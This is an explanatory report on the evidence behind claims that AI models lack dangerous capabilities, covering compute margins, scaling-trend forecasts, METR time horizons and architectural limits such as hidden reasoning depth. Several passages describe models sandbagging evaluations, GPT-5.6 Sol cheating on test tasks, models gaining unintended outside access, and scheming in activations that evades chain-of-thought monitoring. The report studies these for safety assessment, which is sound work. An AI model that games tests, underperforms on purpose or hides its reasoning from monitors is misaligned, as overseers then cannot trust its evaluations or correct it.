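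Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than rely on the exemption. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattack and autonomy, and the model stayed below the levels of concern that Anthropic had set in advance. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly final version, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did an initial exploration of its autonomy. The case therefore shows that a large gain in a relevant skill can occur within a 4x margin, but it doesn't show that the margin would have exempted a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests might have underestimated what a version without safety training could do.

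A year later, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither trigger relative to Claude Opus 4, so new evaluations were "not required". Anthropic again ran tests anyway, this time automated ones, to track progress and check its assumptions. In both cases, new evaluations as well as the margin supported the claim about the model.

More recently, Anthropic has used a margin based on test scores instead of compute. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concludes that the model is below the threshold for automated AI research because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This inference is reasonable if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and the evaluations cover the skills that matter. The comparison also makes it explicit that the conclusion depends on test scores, which a multiple of effective compute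 can obscure.

### Counting operations instead

Using raw compute avoids the circularity in measuring the new model. Evaluators can count training operations without prompting the model, so neither a bad prompt nor sandbagging changes the count. An outsider could in principle check the count against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

This makes raw compute attractive to lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the invented example, C would cross that line but A and B would not. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with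 more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the line a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The drafters evidently thought that the same amount of compute could be more dangerous in some fields than in others.

These thresholds decide which developers have additional duties, and it would be a mistake to treat them as certifying that models below them are harmless or lack a dangerous capability. The same amount of compute also produces more capable models over time, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Estimates of this progress range from about 3x to about 60x a year, partly because they count different things. Some cover only how efficiently models learn to predict text, while others cover the total reduction in compute needed to match an existing model, including the effects of better data and post-training.

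| Gain in efficiency | Compute that matches today's 10²⁵ operations after one year | After two years | Time for a hundredfold margin to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 60x a year | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |

At the lower rate, a regulator could keep a threshold at roughly the same level of capability by revising it every year or two. At the higher rate, a model trained two years from now with less than a thousandth of the compute could match a model that is at the threshold today. A developer who wants to use raw compute as evidence therefore has to convert it to effective compute by correcting for algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate that correction from the measured performance of models.

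Training compute also leaves out inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model can write thousands of words of intermediate work before it replies, and a user can run it many times and keep the best result.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is more capable but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so this is an outside estimate. If the estimate is right, a rule that exempted any model trained with no more raw compute than its tested predecessor would have exempted GPT-5 from testing.

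No number of training operations is safe or dangerous in itself. A developer who claims that models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations can't help build a weapon is relying mainly on past evaluations of models that size. If those evaluations tested recall of facts but not troubleshooting, they show only that models below the threshold recall few facts. A developer who uses raw compute as evidence doesn't need to elicit the new model's best performance, but the argument still depends on how well earlier evaluators elicited the older models' best performance, which threats they considered and where they set the pass mark.

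### The case for compute as a first screen

One advantage of evaluating older models is that people have had years to fine-tune them, connect them to tools and try to misuse them, so any weakness in the original tests has had time to show. But a record without incidents would not rule out the most serious harms, because few people attempt them. Some of this evidence also applies to a new model trained with far less compute than a well-studied old one, provided that the new model's developer accounts for better training methods and heavier use of inference-time compute.

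Compute can inform the prior probability that a model is dangerous. The earlier examples assumed a 20% prior. Suppose instead that a model used a hundredth of the compute of models that people have studied for years without finding the capability, and that this justifies a prior of 2%. If the model then failed an evaluation with a 10% miss rate, the probability that it has the capability would fall to 0.2%, compared with 2.4% from the original prior. The 2% is illustrative, and it would be too low if the older studies had looked for the wrong skill. It would also need revising as training methods improve, which could erase a hundredfold margin within about thirteen months to four years.

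Defenders of compute margins can also argue that they save work. Full evaluations take skilled people a long time, and most models are nowhere near a dangerous level. Anthropic found that under its earlier three-month schedule, its teams had to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. A quick compute screen lets evaluators concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous. It also spares small developers from proving that small models are harmless.

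A compute screen can also be used before a model is finished. Under version 2.2, if a model required stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, Anthropic would compare its effective compute with that of any model still in training. If the new model reached the same level, Anthropic would pause its training until the security was in place. Overestimating effective compute would cause an unnecessary pause, which is a much less serious error than missing a dangerous model.

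For this purpose, a developer can set the trigger low and accept false alarms. In the earlier scoring example, lowering it from 4x to 2x would have caught the badly prompted model, which still showed 2.5x. The developer could also set a trigger for raw compute and run the full tests if either measure exceeded its trigger. This would help because a bad prompt can lower measured performance without changing the operation count. Both triggers could still miss models that improve mainly through later training or inference-time compute. To cover these, a developer could require new tests before every major release, as Anthropic did in practice with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

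The screen gives the least reassurance about the largest frontier models. When a developer trains a model with more effective compute than any before it, there is no older model of the same strength whose record could be evidence that the new one lacks a dangerous capability. The developer can only extrapolate from the scores of smaller models, beyond the range that anyone has tested.

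## Extrapolating scaling trends

To extrapolate, a developer plots earlier models' scores on a test against their training compute, release dates or general ability, fits a curve, and uses it to predict the new model's score. If the prediction falls short of the capability threshold by much more than the usual forecasting error, the developer can claim that the model lacks the capability before testing or even training it.

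METR extrapolated from a trend when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had already concluded from its assessment of GPT-5 that modest further development was very unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or copy itself and escape control. METR judged that the new model was in line with the trend and had no critical change in its design or training incentives, and called it a low-risk improvement. It also extended its forecast to the next six months of development, provided the trend held.

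### From training loss to task scores

The best-established trends concern training loss, or error in predicting text. Within one family of models, loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

L = c / C^γ + h,

where researchers fit c, γ and h to smaller training runs, and h is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If γ is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above h. Developers plan expensive training runs around such laws. But safety frameworks don't define danger in terms of loss, so a developer still has to convert a predicted loss into a predicted score on some task.

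Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how scores on multiple-choice tests become hard to predict from compute, using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They first measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Scoring only whether the model's top choice was correct weakened the correlation further.

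To predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the top wrong option 1%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is more likely to produce the correct answer unprompted, but it gets the question wrong.

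Many tasks follow no simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse as models improved, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The experimental setup also mattered. Scores on one commonsense quiz rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties. For now, a developer who relies on a trend has to show that the dangerous capability is one of the predictable ones, which is hard to do before any model has it.

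*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of the field, cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size and even architecture, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer who filters out dangerous material changes that data. A curve fitted to unfiltered models would then probably overstate the filtered model's knowledge of the removed subject, which is safer than understating it, but it could overstate or understate the model's other skills.

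### Forecasting methods and their errors

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the conversion from loss by predicting task scores from other task scores. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 open models from 21 families. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in those results, and the first of them, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Their forecast has two parts:

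score = σ(β · S + α), and S ≈ θ log C + ν.

Here S stands for the model's three numbers, C is its training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The values of θ and ν differ between model families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others.

The researchers fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They accurately predicted performance on four tasks that others had described as improving suddenly, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Predictions from raw training compute were much less accurate. Their May 2024 forecasts also proved accurate for models released over the following months, including Llama 3.1 405B. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, but GPT-4 and Claude 2 were almost the only models available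 for that test. Because S comes from benchmark scores, the method's forecasts are not independent of behavioral evidence.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted general ability or an Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and then predicted the benchmark score from that.

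| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error starting from compute | Typical error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through general ability | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 40% and sets the threshold at 60%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model's chance of reaching the threshold is under 1% with the most accurate method and about 15% with the least accurate. The lower figure may be too optimistic for a long-range forecast, because some of the test periods covered only two months.

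Differences in elicitation can matter more than the choice of method. When Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold. Extrapolating from their own tests, they expected models to reach 90% in January 2028, but including the best public results moved the forecast to around March 2026. A developer who used only the simple tests would have claimed that models would lack this capability for nearly two years longer.

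Newer methods have reduced the average prediction error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to continue a model's accuracy curve, and reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. However, an average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence of the error on one dangerous task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers can attain at a given scale, rather than the average performance. This estimate is more relevant to an inability claim, because an attacker will look for the best available version of a model.

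### Sudden jumps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), called an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. By this definition, a trend across smaller models can't show that a larger model lacks an emergent ability. Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability might result from how performance was measured. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that sharp jumps on all-or-nothing measures became smooth curves when they used finer measures of the same models' performance.

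The success rate on a task with many steps can jump even when reliability at each step improves gradually. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that is 80% reliable at each step completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% reliability the figure is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. The jump is real for the attacker, who needs the whole attack to work. A developer could get earlier warning by plotting the reliability of single steps, provided that the threat model lists the right ones.

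Other researchers have found jumps that finer measurement does not remove. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that capabilities appear sharply even in plots of the probability of the correct token, while overall loss falls smoothly. One explanation is that a model learns many small skills abruptly at different times, so the average looks smooth. Altering a few units in the model's attention layers could also bring out a capability before it arose naturally. A score near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is far from having the skill.

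Better prompting can also cause a jump. For example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Developers have to make decisions before that dispute is settled, and even a smooth curve can be hard to read near its bottom. On the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues use, raising a score from 0.1% to 0.5% takes as much underlying improvement as raising it from 50% to 83%. On a test with 200 questions, the smaller rise is less than one extra correct answer. Several models in a row could therefore score zero while their underlying ability improves quickly.

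### Time horizons

METR's time horizon replaces the test score with a length of time. Software engineers attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful ones take, or uses an expert's value where it lacks usable measurements. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half. For GPT-4 it is about four minutes.

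If a model's horizon is H, the threshold is T, and horizons double every D days, a model will reach the threshold in D × log₂(T / H) days. A threshold eight times today's horizon is three doublings away. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days from models released since 2024, and about 196 days from the whole series since 2019. Three doublings would take 267 days at the first rate and 588 days at the second. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent commentary, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If so, a developer who plans for the faster rate will only retest earlier than necessary.

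The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the true value were at the top of that range, a threshold eight times the central estimate would be 1.9 doublings away, or 168 days at the faster rate.

An October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), raises a further problem with counting doublings. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no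 reason to assume that the same relationship between length and difficulty would hold for longer ones. If difficulty flattened out again beyond that point, a small improvement in a model could double its horizon three times. They do not dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, the last model in the series.

A model can also complete some tasks that are much longer than its 50% horizon. Suppose each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. The model would then complete one in nine tasks that are eight times as long as its horizon, and ten independent attempts would give it a 69% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Repeating a failed attack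 therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, but an attacker who can choose among many targets may not need to repeat it.

### How scoring changes the forecast

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on enough tasks that the result depended on how METR scored those attempts. If a developer had set a threshold of about 90 hours, it would have been eight times METR's standard estimate.

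| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated 50% horizon | Time to the threshold at 89 days per doubling | At 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) | 267 days | 588 days |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) | 31 days | 68 days |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Already past it | Already past it |

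METR (2026) does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is well beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring honest work, but some ways of cheating take skill, and an attacker would not mind if the model broke the rules.

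Whether OpenAI's models stayed on trend also depends on the scoring. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol about seven months apart. Given the earlier model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, the longer doubling time predicts a horizon of about 6 hours for the later model, and the shorter one predicts 14 or 15 hours. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours falls between these predictions, so the later model seems to be on trend, but 71 or 270 hours would be far above both predictions.

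METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to form a view of the model. This is sensible when the direct measurement fails, but a developer could not cite METR's view as new evidence that the trend is continuing, because that view was based partly on the trend.

### Trends that models overtook

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. Models released in 2026 exceeded the faster trend, as the institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). A developer who thought a cyber threshold was three doublings away would have expected models to reach it in two years under the first estimate and in fourteen months under the second.

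Another forecast, of how well models do when they cannot write out their reasoning, failed within months. Researchers using data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model gets nearly everything in the test suite right, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

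ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best model score of 0.5% when it released the benchmark in March 2026. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. This shows that a developer can infer little from a score near zero about how long it has before a model gains the capability. It was not a case of a scaling law failing, because nobody had a long series of earlier scores to extrapolate from.

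These cases are not a random sample, since people notice a broken trend more readily than one that holds. The forecasts that Ruan and colleagues published in advance did hold. But in all three surprises, models were more capable than the trend predicted, which is the kind of error that undermines a claim of inability. In the cyber case, even switching to a faster trend still underestimated them. A developer who extrapolates from the fastest observed doubling time should still allow for a model that exceeds the forecast.

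### Catching a score that is too low

Evaluators can also use a trend to spot a suspiciously low test result. Balesni and colleagues propose testing models at regular intervals of general capability, which developers might measure by effective compute. If scores on a dangerous-capability test usually rise with model size, a larger model whose score falls or stays level may be sandbagging, and evaluators should investigate.

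For example, suppose three successive models scored 20%, 30% and 40%, and evaluators expected the fourth to score 50%. One of the better forecasting methods in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison had a typical error of 9.5 points. A score of 31% would fall short of the forecast by twice that error, which would justify another round of elicitation. If the model deliberately underperformed and scored 43%, nobody would notice, because the 7-point shortfall is within the normal error.

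Balesni and colleagues attach three conditions to the argument:

- The capability must scale predictably enough for evaluators to forecast it, even if some abilities emerge suddenly.
- The scaling laws behind the forecast must be accurate.
- The models must be comparable, differing only in size and in the compute used for training or for answering.

They think some abilities really can emerge suddenly, and that a sudden gain in the ability to sandbag would be especially harmful. If a new architecture makes a model much more capable than its compute would suggest, they recommend testing more versions with different amounts of compute to fill the gap.

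The third condition is the hardest to meet at the frontier, where developers change the data, training methods and architecture between releases. Evaluators also change their tests. When METR moved to a new set of tasks and new software in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older models were no longer publicly available. METR also says on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases. A developer with access to its old models could build a more consistent series of results.

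A low score can also have an innocent cause. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Much of the explanation was how METR had scored the model's cheating, but someone who saw only the chart might have suspected a plateau or deliberate failure. The comparison was still useful if it led evaluators to read the transcripts. A result exactly on trend gives limited reassurance, because evaluators may have under-elicited every model in the series by a similar amount.

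### Which assumptions a trend reuses

METR (2025) lists extrapolation separately from capability evaluations among the evidence for its risk assessments. But the extrapolated data points are themselves evaluation results, so a trend depends on the same assumptions about threat coverage, task coverage and task relevance. In the earlier troubleshooting example, a longer series of recall scores would improve only the forecast of recall.

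A forecast from a trend also depends on where the threshold is set, so an error in the threshold causes an error in the estimated time remaining. If danger begins at half the stated threshold, the earlier example has two doublings left instead of three, and the developer has 178 days instead of 267 at the faster rate.

Sufficient elicitation is a partial exception, since a trend can show that evaluators elicited less of the newest model's ability than of its predecessors'. In the earlier example, poor elicitation and sandbagging caused half of the evaluations' 10% miss rate. If evaluators caught two-fifths of those failures by comparing results with the trend, the miss rate would fall to 8%, and the probability that the model has the capability would fall from 2.4% to 2.0%.

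Unlike a single evaluation, a trend gives an estimate of how soon better training, prompting and tools will make an inability claim out of date. The estimate mostly concerns future models, though. Fine-tuning an existing model on the missing skill could make the claim out of date sooner.

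## Architectural arguments: what a model cannot do by construction

Unlike a scaling trend, which can break, a limit in a model's design applies however quickly other models improve. In the simplest case, Balesni and colleagues infer from GPT-2's architecture and training data that it cannot process audio.

GPT-2 accepts only tokens from a fixed list of 50,257, each of which stands for a piece of text, so it has no input for sound. The argument works because we know the task requires an operation, taking in a sound wave, that the design leaves out. A user could write the wave out as numbers, but telephone-quality sound takes 8,000 numbers a second and GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time. GPT-2 also never learned what such numbers mean, though that limit comes from its training data.

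GPT-2 can't process audio, but a spy who wanted its help with recorded conversations could run them through a speech recognizer and paste in the transcript. An inability claim is about a harm, so a developer who argues from architecture also has to show that nobody can cause the harm without the excluded operation, and the model's design can't show that.

### Missing tools and memory

An affordance is anything a model can act through, such as a web browser, a robot arm or a memory that lasts between conversations. A developer might argue that a model without a browser cannot attack a website, or that a model that forgets each conversation cannot run a month-long campaign. Such limits are easy to verify but usually also easy to remove, because a scaffold can supply the missing affordance from outside the model.

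Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such additions improve performance, measured in training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the addition as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

| Addition | What the model gains | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training |
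|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | A calculator, search engine, question-answering system, translator and calendar | More than 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT | A web browser | More than 13x on answering questions | About 0.01% |
| Memory retrieval | Stored text similar to what it is reading | More than 43x on one text-prediction dataset, less on others | Under 3.3% |
| LATS agent | A memory, and copies of itself to share the work | More than 10x on short programming exercises | None |

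With its tools, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the benchmarks in the first row. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single one. The gains are also often confined to one kind of task. Still, most of the additions they surveyed were worth more than 5x, above the fourfold increase in effective compute that used to trigger a full retest at Anthropic.

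Additions like these still help later models, as the earlier results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Astra's gain came from features that helped it manage its context, a form of memory.

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to hold without safeguards. If a developer withholds a browser that anyone with the weights could attach in an afternoon, the missing browser is a safeguard, not evidence that the model is too weak to do harm. It may be a good safeguard for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

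Balesni and colleagues add that a highly autonomous system could acquire affordances that its deployer did not intend it to have. A model that can write and run code might install a browser, and one with money might rent a server. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models gained access to outside systems, which nobody had meant to give them. A developer who relies on a missing tool therefore has to show that the model cannot obtain it, usually with a capability evaluation.

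### Storage capacity

A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, so a small enough model cannot have memorized everything an attacker needs. A billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold at most 16 billion bits, and in practice models store much less.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of each country, and found that the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data, which has no patterns, so a model could predict it only by memorizing it. Across hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per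 parameter.

Suppose the dangerous material is a 300-kilobyte document, about 50,000 words of plain text. That is 2.4 million bits even without compression.

| Basis for the limit | Capacity of a model with a billion parameters | Share the document would take | Documents of this size that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2 bits per parameter | 2 billion bits | 0.12% | About 830 |
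| Morris and colleagues, 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 billion bits | 0.07% | 1,500 |
| File size, 16 bits per parameter | 16 billion bits | 0.015% | About 6,700 |

Both estimates lead to the same conclusion. The document would fail to fit only if the model had fewer than about 1.2 million parameters on the first estimate, or 670,000 on the second. Even the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has room for more than a thousand such documents.

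The document has to compete for space with the rest of the training data. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens has room for an average of only about 0.0001 bits per token. This average provides little evidence about one document, because models don't spread their capacity evenly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each training document began with the name of its source, such as wikipedia.org, models learned to favor the sources richest in knowledge.

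A model that has run out of room to memorize may also start to generalize, which is the more worrying ability. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorize until they reach capacity and then begin to learn patterns that apply beyond the training examples. A small model trained on many laboratory protocols might retain none of them and still learn how protocols go wrong.

The capacity argument is better suited to harms that require a very large number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database. If an attack depended on recalling that many facts, a model with a billion parameters could not support it from memory. The attacker could still give the model a search tool, and a 300-kilobyte document would fit in the prompt of many current models.

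Fine-tuning can also add storage. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2 bits per adapter parameter, and the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 1.2 million parameters could hold the whole document. However, adapters on several smaller models failed to memorize any sequence from the largest datasets within the time allowed.

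### Problems that take many steps

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, are also limited in how many computations they can do in sequence. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. This makes it harder for a transformer to solve problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

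Theorists have shown that a transformer of fixed depth that must answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds. If a widely held conjecture is true, that class excludes the problem of tracking a ball under one of five cups through a written list of swaps of arbitrary length. A person can solve this problem by working through the list in order. No prompt or training run could get round the transformer's limit, because it applies to every possible setting of the weights.

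The limit largely disappears once the model can write down intermediate steps (its chain of thought), because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the number of steps matters. The last row of the table comes from the summary of their results in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

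| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most a slightly larger class, called L |
| In proportion to n | Step-by-step tracking problems such as the cups |
| In proportion to some power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for models that compute with limited numerical precision.

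Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results don't show that a transformer can learn to use its written steps well. An inability claim needs only the negative results, and that caveat doesn't apply to them, because training can't teach a model to compute something that no setting of its weights can compute.

But those results concern inputs that grow without limit, and they don't usefully limit what a model can do on short problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can solve tracking problems like the cups if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so going from a thousand swaps to a million takes only about twice as many layers. A real attack plan might have twenty steps, and the theory does not imply that a model with a hundred layers couldn't handle them.

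The limit matters for harms that depend on hidden reasoning, such as a model planning sabotage while its written reasoning looks innocent. It is irrelevant to most kinds of misuse, because somebody using a model to plan a cyberattack, for example, has no reason to stop it from writing out its reasoning.

### Reasoning without visible steps

Balesni and colleagues distinguish a model that can scheme only in readable text from one that can scheme entirely within its activations. If evaluators can show that a model needs readable text to scheme, they can monitor that text for an intention to sandbag. If the model can plan in its activations, Balesni and colleagues think nobody could currently show such monitoring to be reliable. Evidence that a model's hidden reasoning is limited could therefore support the assumption that evaluations sufficiently elicited its capabilities.

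*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform between one readable output and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 4,096 numbers, for example, has a depth of 12, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest and at most 11,662 for the largest. The calculation needs only the design of the network, so a developer can do it before training.

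Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under a slightly different definition:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, S is the length of the input in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies it to an invented model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072.

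| Change to the design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Twice the input length | 5,220 |
| Twice the width, d | 5,400 |
| Twice the layers | 10,320 |
| Running all the layers four times before each token | 20,640 |
| A thousand steps of reasoning in activations, with no text between them | 5,160,000 |

Making a standard transformer bigger adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The last two rows describe different designs. A looped transformer reuses its layers several times for each token, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on depth in terms of model size and input length for a model that can read and write a lasting memory that people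 can't interpret.

The figure also depends on a judgment about which intermediate outputs people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable standard model if its intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human language. Under that rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish.

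Depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, but not how well the model uses it. GPT-6 Astra is the most important case so far. After press reports that it might be a looped transformer, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation in the same way that extra ordinary layers do. This suggests a modest change. However, Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

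The change in what the model could do was larger. Subramani gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 puzzles that required an immediate answer. In one, the model had to count the letters in the last name of the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, then name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When Subramani identified Belgrade only as the national capital furthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When he also identified the river only by reference to Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. He concludes that Astra can link roughly four or five facts without writing out intermediate steps, compared with two or three for Sol.

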